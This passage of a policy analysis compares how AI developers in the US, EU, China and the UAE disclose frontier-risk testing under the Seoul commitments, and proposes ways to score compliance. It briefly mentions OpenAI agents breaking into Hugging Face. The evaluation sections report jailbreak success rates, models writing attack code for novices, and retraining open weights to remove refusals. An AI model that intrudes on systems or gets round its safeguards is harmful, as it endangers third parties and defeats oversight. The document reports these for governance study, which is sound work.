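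The wording limits this defence. Companies should "still" share "more detailed information" with trusted actors, which implies that the public already has a less detailed version. The promise to publish a safety framework comes from the opening paragraph, not commitment VII, and has no exception for secrets. A file at the regulator's office, however thorough, therefore can't replace Z.ai's missing framework.

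The benefit to society also depends on how a company releases its model. A regulator can order a company to fix a model on its own servers, but people abroad who have downloaded the weights need to know for themselves what the model can do. Open-weight developers such as Z.ai and Mistral therefore have a weaker case for telling only officials.

### One test result, four routes

Imagine that four companies run the same test with the same result. Volunteers without laboratory training try to plan the production of a dangerous virus. They get 20% of the steps right with a search engine and 50% with the company's model. Each company decides that its model is still safe enough to release.

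Under California's law, a large American developer must post summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part by the time it releases the model, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*. The law doesn't define a summary, so the company could print both percentages or write that the model gave novices "moderate" help. The second description would be lawful unless it was materially false or misleading.

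The developer may also redact what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that material, and keep the full version for five years. Readers can at least see where material is missing, which the Seoul text doesn't guarantee. But California lets a company protect a trade secret however much the public would gain from knowing it, whereas the Seoul signatories promised to weigh commercial secrecy against the public benefit.

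If the company kept the model for its own staff, it would not have to publish a report. It would instead send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so a journalist couldn't use that law to obtain one. Commitment VII does not distinguish between internal and released models, because the Seoul signatories promised transparency about development as well as deployment.

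A European company that follows the safety chapter of the Code of Practice would tell officials much more. It must send the AI Office a Model Report before putting the model on the market and keep the report up to date, according to Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text. The public gets summaries of the framework and the Model Report only "as necessary". Smaller companies may give the AI Office less detail. These requirements apply only if the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk, which is uncertain for Mistral's models.

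A Model Report must include the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its model before a user types anything. But the Future of Life Institute found that only two of the nine companies in its July 2026 index, Anthropic and xAI, publish theirs. OpenAI and Google signed the Code but don't publish their system prompts, so officials in Brussels should be able to read instructions that the models' users can't.

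A Chinese company would have no obvious place to send the result. The filing tests mostly concern content, and a company can complete them without testing whether its model helps people grow viruses. Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, discussed this gap in an interview. Frontier regulation in China doesn't require regular red-teaming and depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government", according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of political scientist Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter.

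If the company had signed the Chinese commitments, it would also have promised to inform the public about potential risks through model documentation, service agreements or similar means. The transparency clause in CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), the revised text of that pledge, has no exception for secrets. That looks stricter than Seoul, but the clause doesn't mention test results either. A sentence in the user agreement warning that the model "may produce harmful content" would arguably satisfy it.

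At G42, the result could reach the board, where Emirati officials and Microsoft's president would hear it. No Emirati law appears to require G42 to publish it, and its one transparency report contains no results of this kind. The public would therefore probably learn most from the American company, even though the European company would tell its regulator more.

### The CAICT tests

Chinese institutions publish some results on dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 CAICT, the think tank that coordinates the Chinese commitments, tested 15 open-source models on writing and interpreting computer code. Nine were Alibaba's Qwen models, four were Z.ai's GLM models and two came from DeepSeek. CAICT rated one model as controllable risk, three as low risk, nine as medium risk and two as high risk.

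In the detailed results, people without expertise got working attack code from the models in 32.7% of attempts, according to AI Safety in China. In 9.5% of cases, the code could do real harm without changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of the more advanced attempts to get around their safeguards, and resisted only 53.7% of testers' requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes.

An American company that published such figures about its own model would partly fulfil commitment VII. But these figures came from CAICT, not the developers. CAICT first published them in full on 24 November, four months after the tests, and anyone could download the models in the meantime.

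CAICT also anonymised most of the results in its November report, as ChinAI points out. One finding concerns "a domestic reasoning large model released in 2025" whose rate of harmful output rose by 200% when testers tried to elicit such output. A business choosing a model can't act on that finding without knowing which model it describes.

Readers can still work out from the totals that at least five of Alibaba's nine coding models were at medium or high risk. Eleven of the 15 models were in those categories, and DeepSeek and Z.ai had only six models between them. But a customer can't tell from this whether a particular Qwen model was one of them.

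CAICT did name DeepSeek's R1 in one case. In a joint test with Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, it found that 6% of the model's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories. So CAICT has no absolute rule against naming companies, although "sensitive" content is a different concern from working attack code.

The results were also easy to miss. Ding had noticed that CAICT's safety benchmark covered subjects such as power-seeking by AI in April 2024, but that its update for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucinations (invented facts). In ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, Ding described the benchmark's scope as shrinking, then corrected this later after finding the coding tests. If someone who regularly translates Chinese documents on AI can overlook these results, an ordinary user of Qwen is unlikely to find them.

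CAICT planned a more open process for 2026. It invited companies to register their models for tests in June and July, and would then issue certificates and publicise the results. Named results would be an improvement. But because registration is voluntary, a company that expects a bad result can choose not to register, so the published scores may make Chinese models look safer than they are.

Disclosure is also limited to what has been measured. CAICT acknowledged in its November report that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. The report did not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear risks. AI Safety in China called this surprising, because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed such risks.

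### What companies disclosed under the Chinese pledge

CAICT began collecting examples of how companies carry out the Chinese commitments in March 2025. That July, it and the AI Industry Alliance launched a website about the commitments. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), the site has short summaries of 43 "common practices" for the six original commitments. It also lists five new signatories alongside the original 17: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms company ZTE.

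This was quick for a voluntary pledge, since the companies had signed only seven months earlier. But Concordia AI found the disclosures fairly generic, without detail on individual companies' practices. A reader can learn what signatories commonly do about red-teaming, for example, but not whether Alibaba red-teamed its latest model, what it looked for or what it found.

DeepSeek's part in the commitments is disputed. AI Frontiers reported that the company was "conspicuously absent" from the second round, which suggests that it refused to sign. One objection is that there was nothing new to sign. On this view, the July text described future work, and DeepSeek and others had only just disclosed how they were carrying out the first version.

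The objection seems right about the signature. The July text named no companies, and Concordia AI describes the five new signatories as joining the original 17. CAICT's "disclosure actions" and tests under the new text had also not yet happened. The list that DeepSeek is missing from may never have existed, so its absence is poor evidence that the company had lost interest.

The objection is less convincing about disclosure. DeepSeek may well have told CAICT a lot about its safety work, but the public saw only summaries that don't separate one company's practices from another's. DeepSeek could have carried out every practice on the site or only a few.

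### Who learns about an incident?

A test shows what a model could do, whereas an incident has already happened, so the public might expect to hear about it sooner. The rules mostly don't work that way:

| | EU Code of Practice | California | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What to report | Serious incidents throughout a model's life | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Unlawful content and misuse by users |
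| To whom | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | Cyberspace Administration and other authorities |
| First report | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | "Timely", with no fixed number of days |
| Follow-up | Updates every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | Optional amended report | No set schedule |
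| What the public learns | No routine publication | Anonymised yearly summary from January 2027 | Enforcement totals |

The details of the Code and the Chinese rules come from the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). New York's law will use California's four kinds of incident. Its 72-hour reporting period starts once a company knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened, so a company can't gain time by delaying a formal conclusion. In the UAE, G42 doesn't appear to have a comparable duty.

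Jurisdictions differ on which incidents a company must report. If a thief copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the EU Code would require the company to report the theft as a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. In California, the theft of weights is a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. China's rules on generative AI would not clearly cover the theft, although its general cybersecurity rules might.

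If a chatbot wrote a poem calling for the overthrow of the Chinese Communist Party, a Chinese provider would have to remove the poem, correct the model and report the incident, but officials in California and the European Union would have no interest in it.

California and China are alike in giving the public aggregate information. California's incident reports are exempt from its public records law, and the yearly summary will combine them without naming companies. In China, the Cyberspace Administration publishes totals from its enforcement campaigns. In the first phase of one campaign, it acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents and removed over six million pieces of unlawful information, according to a July 2026 digest by the law firm Merits & Tree.

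The Cyberspace Administration names companies, but mainly to praise them. It credited MiniMax, for example, with promptly spotting and blocking attempts to write viruses and phishing software with AI. A Seoul signatory would care about such misuse, but the agency didn't say how many attempts there were or whether any succeeded.

Companies also differ in what they disclose and to whom. Z.ai told the institute in 2025 that it had a round-the-clock emergency duty roster, could return a model to an earlier version within 12 hours, and had set up contacts with government agencies for each area of risk, such as biology or cyberattacks. OpenAI answered in 2026 that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body, although the laws that apply to it may still require this. However, OpenAI had published nine reports on attempts to misuse its models by February 2026, while the institute lists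 none from Z.ai.

These voluntary reports are useful, but companies choose what goes into them. OpenAI's and Anthropic's mostly describe criminals and foreign governments trying to exploit a model, and end with the company stopping them. Companies have less reason to write about their own failures.

The American developers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also agreed, through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The forum announced in February 2026 that members had shared such information, but did not specify which companies or what kinds of incident were involved. The Seoul signatories had affirmed that they would "work toward information sharing", and sharing among companies plausibly counts, even though outsiders learn almost nothing from it.

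### Do national cultures explain who talks?

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) offers a partly cultural explanation for Chinese companies' low grades. It notes that the grades reward self-governance and information-sharing, norms that are "far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture". It adds that Chinese companies rely less on self-governance because the state already regulates them. These explanations are separate, since habits of reticence would make a company say little to any stranger who asks, whereas regulation would mainly make a published safety policy seem unnecessary.

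The institute's own survey is a reasonable test of the first explanation, because answering it is voluntary everywhere. It covers matters that companies often keep private, such as whistleblowing policies and the internal use of new models. Over three editions, the companies responded as follows:

| Company | Headquarters | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | United States | Yes | Yes | Yes |
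| Z.ai | China | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | United States | No | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | United States (parent company) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | United States | No | No | Yes |
| xAI | United States | Yes | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | China | No | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | Not assessed | No | No |
| Mistral AI | France | Not assessed | Not assessed | No |

The first column comes from *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025). Only OpenAI and Z.ai answered the survey every time, and in July 2025 Z.ai was more forthcoming than Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. National culture can't easily explain that, or why xAI stopped answering and Meta started within a year. It could still explain why DeepSeek and Alibaba have never answered, but Mistral's lack of response would then need a different explanation.

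Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, also signed an open letter in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. No leader of any other company in the index signed it. The reason may simply be that Zhang is more willing than his competitors to discuss these risks in public, rather than anything about Chinese culture.

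A broader measure gives even less support to the cultural explanation. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers out of 100 on how openly they describe their models and practices. The average was about 41. DeepSeek and Alibaba were in the middle group, which averaged 36, along with Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta. The bottom group, which averaged 15, included Mistral, xAI and the image company Midjourney.

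IBM was in the top group, which averaged 78, although it has never published a full safety framework. A company can therefore be open about its models in general without being open about severe risks. That may help explain the Chinese results, since DeepSeek and Alibaba publish weights and technical papers but no thresholds. They seem comfortable telling engineers how their models work, so general secrecy probably isn't why they haven't published a safety framework.

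Companies also choose whom to answer. Meta wrote its own transparency report for that index in 2025, when it was still ignoring the Future of Life Institute's survey. Anthropic did not write one, so the index's researchers prepared it, as they did for Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Based on this exercise alone, Anthropic would have looked like one of the secretive companies.

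Regulation explains more of the difference in disclosure than culture does, but it mainly explains who receives the information. Chinese companies have a regulator to report to and little legal pressure to publish anything about severe risks. California law requires American companies to publish, and some did so years earlier because customers, staff and journalists expected it. Mistral is under a European system in which a confidential report can satisfy officials, and it has said very little in public.

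Answering a survey isn't the same as publishing. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute recorded xAI's safety framework as "substantially implemented", based on the company's survey response. In July 2026, when xAI did not respond, the institute changed the entry to "in progress". Meta's entry changed from unclear to "substantially implemented" in the first edition for which it answered the survey. The institute listed Z.ai's framework as published in November, though METR had found no published framework from Z.ai by December, and then listed it as unpublished in July.

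## Can compliance be checked in the same way everywhere?

Whether a company has a safety framework should be the easiest part of compliance to check, but the Future of Life Institute and METR disagreed about whether Z.ai had one. It is harder to check whether a company follows its framework, and harder still to check whether the risk from its models stays below the threshold.

### Existence, conduct and risk

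A developer's framework might promise to test, before release, whether each model could help someone make biological weapons. Anyone can confirm online that the document exists. Someone would have to see the test records and the minutes of the release decision, or interview staff, to confirm that the company ran the tests and acted on them. Confirming that the risk is low enough requires testing the model, trying to break its safeguards, and comparing the results with a threshold precise enough to show whether the model exceeds it.

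Whether a company complied with its framework doesn't establish whether its model is safe. A company could follow its framework fully and still release a dangerous model because its tests were poor, or skip every test and release a harmless one.

Who can get the evidence depends on the legal system:

| | Does a framework exist? | Does the company follow it? | Is the risk below the threshold? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
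| United States | Anyone, for developers that state law covers | State attorneys general; reviewers the company invites, such as METR | Government testers, if the company agrees |
| European Union | The AI Office; the public may get only a summary | The AI Office, which can demand documents | The AI Office, which can test a model itself |
| China | Anyone, if the company publishes one | Regulators, who look mainly at content | CAICT and other institutes, without a clear official evaluator of severe risks |
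| United Arab Emirates | Anyone, in G42's case | G42's board and any auditors it hires | Testers that G42 lets in |

Open-weight models are an exception in the last column, because anyone with enough computing power can download and test them.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, tests AI models for the American government. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI voluntarily let CAISI evaluate their advanced models, but that CAISI can't stop a release. In China, by contrast, the Cyberspace Administration can refuse a filing, but no body clearly has the job of evaluating frontier risks. The research network behind the 2025 Chinese commitments doesn't test models itself, although several of its members do.

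Asia Society calls this mismatch an "expertise-authority gap". On paper the EU has closed it by giving the AI Office both jobs.

A thorough check can also leave the public knowing very little. Since April 2024, the US Energy Department's nuclear security agency and national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret environment. The testers are probably better placed than anyone to judge those risks, but citizens can't read the results to see whether Anthropic keeps its Seoul commitments.

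### How researchers scored an earlier pledge

In 2023 the White House persuaded fifteen AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included red-teaming, sharing information, protecting model weights and watermarking AI-generated images and sound. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies on whether they had kept these commitments.

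The researchers first divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each copied from the original wording. Red-teaming, for example, became three indicators: whether the company tests its models internally, whether outsiders test them, and whether the tests cover all the risks that the White House listed. The researchers scored 16 companies on each indicator, making 480 judgements in total. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, so leaks and news reports didn't count. Two of them scored every item separately, with a quotation to support each score, and the whole team discussed any disagreements.

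The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that shares information about threats, ranked in the top six. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven scored zero. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. Only the 17% figure is consistent with the paper's other results. The other five companies each met at most two of the three indicators, so the average can't exceed 10 points out of 48, or about 21%.

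The companies did best on watermarking, averaging 92%, but many passed only because they made no models that generate images or sound. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%.

These scores mostly measure whether public evidence exists. OpenAI had the best score, and a year and a half after the study's cut-off date its agents broke into Hugging Face. The score may still have been accurate, since a company can run a red-teaming programme, describe it in public, and still miss something serious. A zero doesn't prove that a company broke its commitment. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the companies had promised public reports under only one of the eight commitments, so some may have kept the others without telling anyone.

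### Applying the method to the Seoul text

A researcher could divide the Seoul commitments into indicators in the same way. Commitment II alone would give several, such as whether a company has set thresholds, explained how it chose them, given examples of intolerable risk, and monitored how close its models are to crossing a threshold. Scoring twenty signatories on fifteen indicators would take 300 judgements, which two people could make in a few weeks.

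The method suits the Seoul text better in one respect than the text it was designed for. Seoul signatories promised to be publicly transparent about how they carry out their other commitments, so if a company publishes nothing, there is at least some reason to think it has broken that promise.

Parts of the pledge that say "as appropriate" don't fit a yes-or-no question, because the scorer first has to decide whether a step was appropriate for that company. If G42 didn't ask the Emirati government about its thresholds, one scorer might record a failure and another might accept that the clause left the choice to G42.

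Companies could also pass because a clause doesn't apply to them, as they did with watermarking. If Samsung has no frontier model, it could get full marks for never releasing one above its thresholds. A better scorecard would add "not applicable" as a third answer and leave those items out of the average.

The White House also revised the scope of its commitments. In July 2023 they covered models more powerful than any in the industry at the time. When eight more companies joined that September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own best model, which brought companies behind the frontier under the commitments. The Seoul text still uses an industry-wide comparison, so a scorer would have to decide, company by company, which models count.

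The indicator on sharing information with governments would be especially hard to apply abroad. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed it, because they had signed agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Wang and colleagues required a company to share non-public information, which Z.ai does whenever it files a service with the Cyberspace Administration. Z.ai would therefore pass on that test alone, even though its filing is mostly about prohibited content. To exclude such filings, the indicator would have to specify information about severe risks.

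Language also makes compliance harder to check. The researchers supplemented their own reading with an automated search in English, which might miss a policy that exists only in Chinese or Arabic. Anyone scoring Z.ai or MiniMax would need to search in Chinese, preferably with someone who knows where Chinese companies put such documents.

### Four companies, scored twice

The effect of these choices is easier to see with a small example. Three questions cover most of what commitments II and IV say about thresholds and holding back:

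- Has the company set thresholds for severe risks?
- Has it assessed a named model against those thresholds?
- Does it hold back any model whose risks it can't keep below them, whatever its competitors do?

Each company below has two scores. The first counts only the company's public documents, and the second also counts equivalent conduct and reports to regulators. "Unknown" means that a regulator may hold the evidence.

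| Question | Anthropic | G42 | Mistral AI | Z.ai |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thresholds | Yes → Yes | Yes → Yes | No → Unknown | No → No |
| Named model assessed | Yes → Yes | No → No | No → Unknown | No → Yes |
| Dangerous model held back | No → Yes | Yes → Yes | No → Unknown | No → Yes |
| Total | 2 → 3 | 2 → 2 | 0 → 0 to 3 | 0 → 2 |

Six of the twelve scores change.

Anthropic has published thresholds and said in November 2026 that its newest model did not meet the threshold for automated research. Judged only by its written commitments, the company fails the third question because it firmly promises to delay in only two situations, both of which depend on competitors. It passes if its conduct also counts, because it delayed its next model that autumn to improve its safeguards.

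G42 says in one sentence of its transparency report that a project "does not proceed" if the company can't reduce the project's risks enough, so on paper it passes the third question. It fails the second question because it has published no results for a named model, and the UAE doesn't appear to have a regulator that would receive them.

Mistral earns no points on its public record. But if the Code of Practice's rules on systemic risk apply to the company, the AI Office should have its confidential framework and model report. Mistral could then deserve three points or none, and only officials in Brussels would know which. Wang and colleagues would give it zero because they counted missing evidence as a no.

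Z.ai gains two points for testing GLM-5.3's hacking ability and delaying the release of its weights. It still fails the first question, because the pass marks in China's filing tests aren't thresholds for severe risk.

Several of these scores could reasonably be different. Z.ai fixed the length of its delay in advance, which isn't quite the same as waiting until the risk is acceptable. G42's sentence is about projects in general and doesn't mention its thresholds. A scorer who accepted conditional promises would give Anthropic all three points on paper. With only three questions, one such decision changes a company's score by a third of the scale.

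### Do equal scores mean equal conduct?

Companies with the same total score can differ in ways that matter to someone deciding which one to trust with a dangerous model. On public documents, Anthropic and G42 both score two. Anthropic has reported on an actual model but won't make a promise to stop that holds regardless of what its rivals do, while G42 has written a rule for stopping but reported no results. When equivalent conduct counts, G42 and Z.ai both score two, although G42 has published no case of applying its rules and Z.ai has a case but no published rules.

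Survey researchers call this a problem of measurement invariance, the requirement that a scale measure the same thing in two groups before it is used to compare them. In California, a published framework is partly a sign of legal duty, because the state can fine a large developer that doesn't publish one. In Abu Dhabi, where no law seems to require it, the same document is a sign of some other motive, such as a wish to reassure foreign partners. A missing framework is also weaker evidence of carelessness in a country where companies normally report to officials.

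Scorers may differ as well as companies. A lawyer trained in Beijing might accept a filing as a way to carry out a promise, while a lawyer trained in California might insist on a public document. Researchers can measure how far such people agree, but the simple percentage of matching answers is misleading, because two people who flipped coins would also agree half the time. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

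κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 if two raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance would produce.

In the White House study, the two scorers agreed on 363 of 480 items, or 75.6%, which Wang and colleagues describe as substantial. If each scorer answered yes about 53% of the time, as in the final scores, they would agree on about 50% of items by chance. Kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, would then be roughly (0.756 − 0.502) ÷ (1 − 0.502), or 0.51, which is moderate on a commonly used scale. Both scorers were researchers on the same team, and they used the same instructions to score mostly American companies. They blamed much of the disagreement on ambiguous wording.

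A test across legal traditions might ask a Californian lawyer and a Beijing lawyer to answer the three questions above for all twenty signatories. The following numbers are invented:

| Invented numbers | Beijing lawyer: yes | Beijing lawyer: no | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Californian lawyer: yes | 18 | 3 | 21 |
| Californian lawyer: no | 15 | 24 | 39 |
| Total | 33 | 27 | 60 |

The two agree on 42 of the 60 items, or 70%. The Californian says yes 35% of the time and the Beijing lawyer 55%. By chance they would both say yes on 19.25% of items (0.35 × 0.55) and both say no on 29.25% (0.65 × 0.45), for a total chance agreement of 48.5%. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.485) ÷ (1 − 0.485), or about 0.42.

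That number means little without a comparison. If two Californian lawyers reached 0.82 with each other and two Beijing lawyers reached 0.80 (also invented), legal training would be a likely cause of the lower agreement between the groups. If every pair scored near 0.42, the wording would probably be too vague to apply consistently. A real study would need several lawyers from each tradition, because two individuals can disagree for reasons unrelated to their legal training.

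In 15 of the 18 disputed items, the Beijing lawyer said yes and the Californian said no. Researchers could then tell both lawyers that reports to regulators don't count and ask them to score again. If kappa, the measure of their agreement, rose sharply, the lawyers had seen the same facts but originally applied different rules.

Kappa can be low even when raters agree on almost everything, if nearly every answer is the same. This could easily happen with companies that publish nothing. Suppose two raters agree that the answer is no on 57 of 60 items, and the other three each get a yes from only one of them. They agree 95% of the time, but kappa is slightly below zero, because two people who almost always say no would agree that often by chance. Researchers should therefore publish the full table along with kappa. Even a high kappa shows only that the raters agree, and they could both be wrong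 about what a company did.

### "They all signed it"

A critic could reply that a public standard is fair because every company accepted it voluntarily, including Zhipu and Mistral in Seoul. The companies promised to publish a framework, so a company without a published one has broken its promise, even if its regulator prefers confidential files. On this view, giving credit for local substitutes changes the promise after the fact and rewards the companies that ignored it.

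This reply seems right for the framework itself. The promise to publish the framework has no exception for secrets and means the same in Paris and Beijing. If anything, a lower standard for Chinese companies would be condescending, since Shanghai AI Laboratory has shown that a Chinese organisation can publish thresholds.

It is less convincing about the promise to hold back a dangerous model. A company that quietly cancels such a model has kept commitment IV, even if it hasn't explained itself as commitment VII requires. Scoring the company zero on both would confuse what it did with what it disclosed. The commitments also allow companies to give some details only to trusted actors, so the public was never going to see all the evidence.

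The sensible solution is to report the two scores separately, without a total. Mistral's entry would then read "no public framework; regulator's evidence unknown", which is less tidy than a grade but more accurate. The reply also applies only to signatories, which excludes DeepSeek and Alibaba.

Wang and colleagues suggest that future pledges could avoid much of the difficulty if companies promised from the start to publish a report, perhaps six months after signing, explaining what they did about each commitment and what they changed because of it. Knowing what changed would be useful in China, where outsiders struggle to tell whether a company is keeping a pledge or just obeying its regulator.

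### Testing the model itself

Testers can avoid many arguments about wording by examining the model directly. Whether a model produces a working exploit doesn't depend on what its developer meant by "adequately mitigated". The US government tested a Seoul signatory's model this way in 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) was complete by 8 July.

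Because the model was open-weight, CAISI didn't need Z.ai's permission to test it. CAISI staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on their own servers. They also repeated two of Z.ai's published benchmark tests to make sure their setup wasn't making the model look worse than it was.

CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, with overall abilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier. On ExploitBench, where a model tries to turn real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks, it earned 21% of the available points, compared with 57% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 41% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

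The results on safeguards were mixed. The model refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when testers used publicly known tricks to get around its safeguards. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks, which call for an attack without stating a criminal purpose. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than the other Chinese models in the test. Z.ai had published no safeguard results of its own, so CAISI's gave the public new information.

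CAISI's measurements of what the model could do don't settle whether Z.ai kept its promise, because Z.ai hadn't published a threshold to compare them with. As with GLM-5.3, the verdict would depend on which other company's threshold a reader borrowed. Direct testing makes a pledge's wording matter less only if someone has already translated that wording into a numerical threshold.

The biology results are also limited because CAISI scored whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. A model that confidently gives useless instructions would look more dangerous than it is.

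CAISI also examined only the model. It couldn't tell whether Z.ai had tested GLM-5.2 for these risks, who approved the release, or whether anyone had argued for waiting. It didn't test the service that Z.ai runs for its own customers, which may have extra filters. In the safeguard tests, the American models had all their public protections switched on, including separate filters for dangerous subjects, while GLM-5.2 ran without additions, as it would for anyone who downloads it. The comparison fairly reflects what users can get, but it sets a finished product against a bare model. The test also favored Z.ai in one way, because CAISI didn't try versions retrained not to refuse, which anyone with the weights can make.

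The tester also has interests of its own. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which controls chip exports to China. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described American leadership in AI as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). CAISI is not well protected from domestic politics either. According to Asia Society, the White House pushed out CAISI's new head in April 2026, after four days in the job, because he had worked for Anthropic.

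In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations, but it released its evaluation of GLM-5.2 on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). There may be an innocent explanation, but a government that published its tests of foreign models and kept its tests of domestic ones secret would give a distorted picture even if every test were accurate.

The assessment itself doesn't look like propaganda. CAISI praised the model's abilities, reported that no publicly known attack had hijacked it when it worked as an agent, and described its own methods in detail. Anyone, including Z.ai, can rerun the public benchmarks, but not the tests on cyber and biology safeguards, whose questions CAISI keeps private. This stops developers from training on the answers, but readers have to trust CAISI on the results most relevant to the Seoul commitments.

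More testers would help. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, American and British government institutes jointly tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, in July 2026 and found that it did not reach the most severe outcome on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. But two allied governments are only a slight improvement on one. Researchers in China have also tested American models. In *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2*, Ma and colleagues (2026), whose team includes researchers from Fudan University in Shanghai, tested American and Chinese models side by side.

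But access is unequal. CAISI can inspect a Chinese open-weight model directly without asking permission, whereas a Chinese institute can reach a closed American model only through the company's service, with its filters in place. Chinese researchers have argued that proper safety assessment requires access to the systems themselves. Asia Society points out that officials in Washington can easily take that as a request for American technology. If governments relied on direct testing alone, they would examine companies that publish their weights more closely than those that keep them secret.

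### What the Paris Call changes

The Paris Call of November 2026 addresses this kind of checking more directly than the Seoul text. Its signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards and tools. They also agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them, according to the text on the Dutch government's website.

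A standard format could make reports much easier to compare. If Anthropic and Mistral both reported how often testers broke their safeguards, using the same definition of an attempt, readers wouldn't have to guess whether "moderate" risk in one report matched "low" risk in the other. But the results that matter most for severe risks are also the most likely to be sensitive, and the signatories decide what counts as sensitive.

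The wording on outside testing is inconsistent. In one passage, all the signatories commit to strict compliance with national safety standards, with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". In the part addressed to developers, the companies support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the same sentence adds "as appropriate". A company could cite the second passage to avoid an outside test.

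The promise to be able to shut models down is firmer, since it covers training and internal use as well as public services. But it applies only to operations the developer controls, so it doesn't cover copies of Mistral's open-weight models on other people's computers.

The declaration sets no deadlines and, as Stanciuc noted, no shared limits on risk. A common testing framework could therefore show that two companies' models are equally dangerous without showing that either company should have held its model back. Of the four companies in the example above, Anthropic and Mistral signed the declaration, but G42 and Z.ai did not. The declaration relies partly on an international network of government testing bodies to make results comparable, and that network had no Chinese or Emirati member when it started in 2024.

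Even the published texts differ slightly. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version list "verification" among the areas that urgently need results. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) has the same sentence without that word. The omission is more likely due to a late edit than a Canadian objection, since the Canadian page describes the statement as still being updated. Such updates would also explain why it lists six governments and the Dutch version lists nine.

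### Can Washington and Beijing check each other?

The two governments with the most relevant companies stayed out of the Paris Call, but in September 2026 they set up their own dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for warning each other about incidents.

The White House announced a channel for "SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while China's State Council announced one for "AI incidents", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House said both leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Both sides probably mean the same technology, but an official who took "super intelligence" literally might not report an accident with an ordinary model.

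In November, before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing these methods is the most promising part of the dialogue for checking the Seoul commitments. If CAISI and a Chinese institute ran the same test on GLM-5.3 and a Claude model and got similar results, neither company could easily dismiss the results as foreign propaganda.

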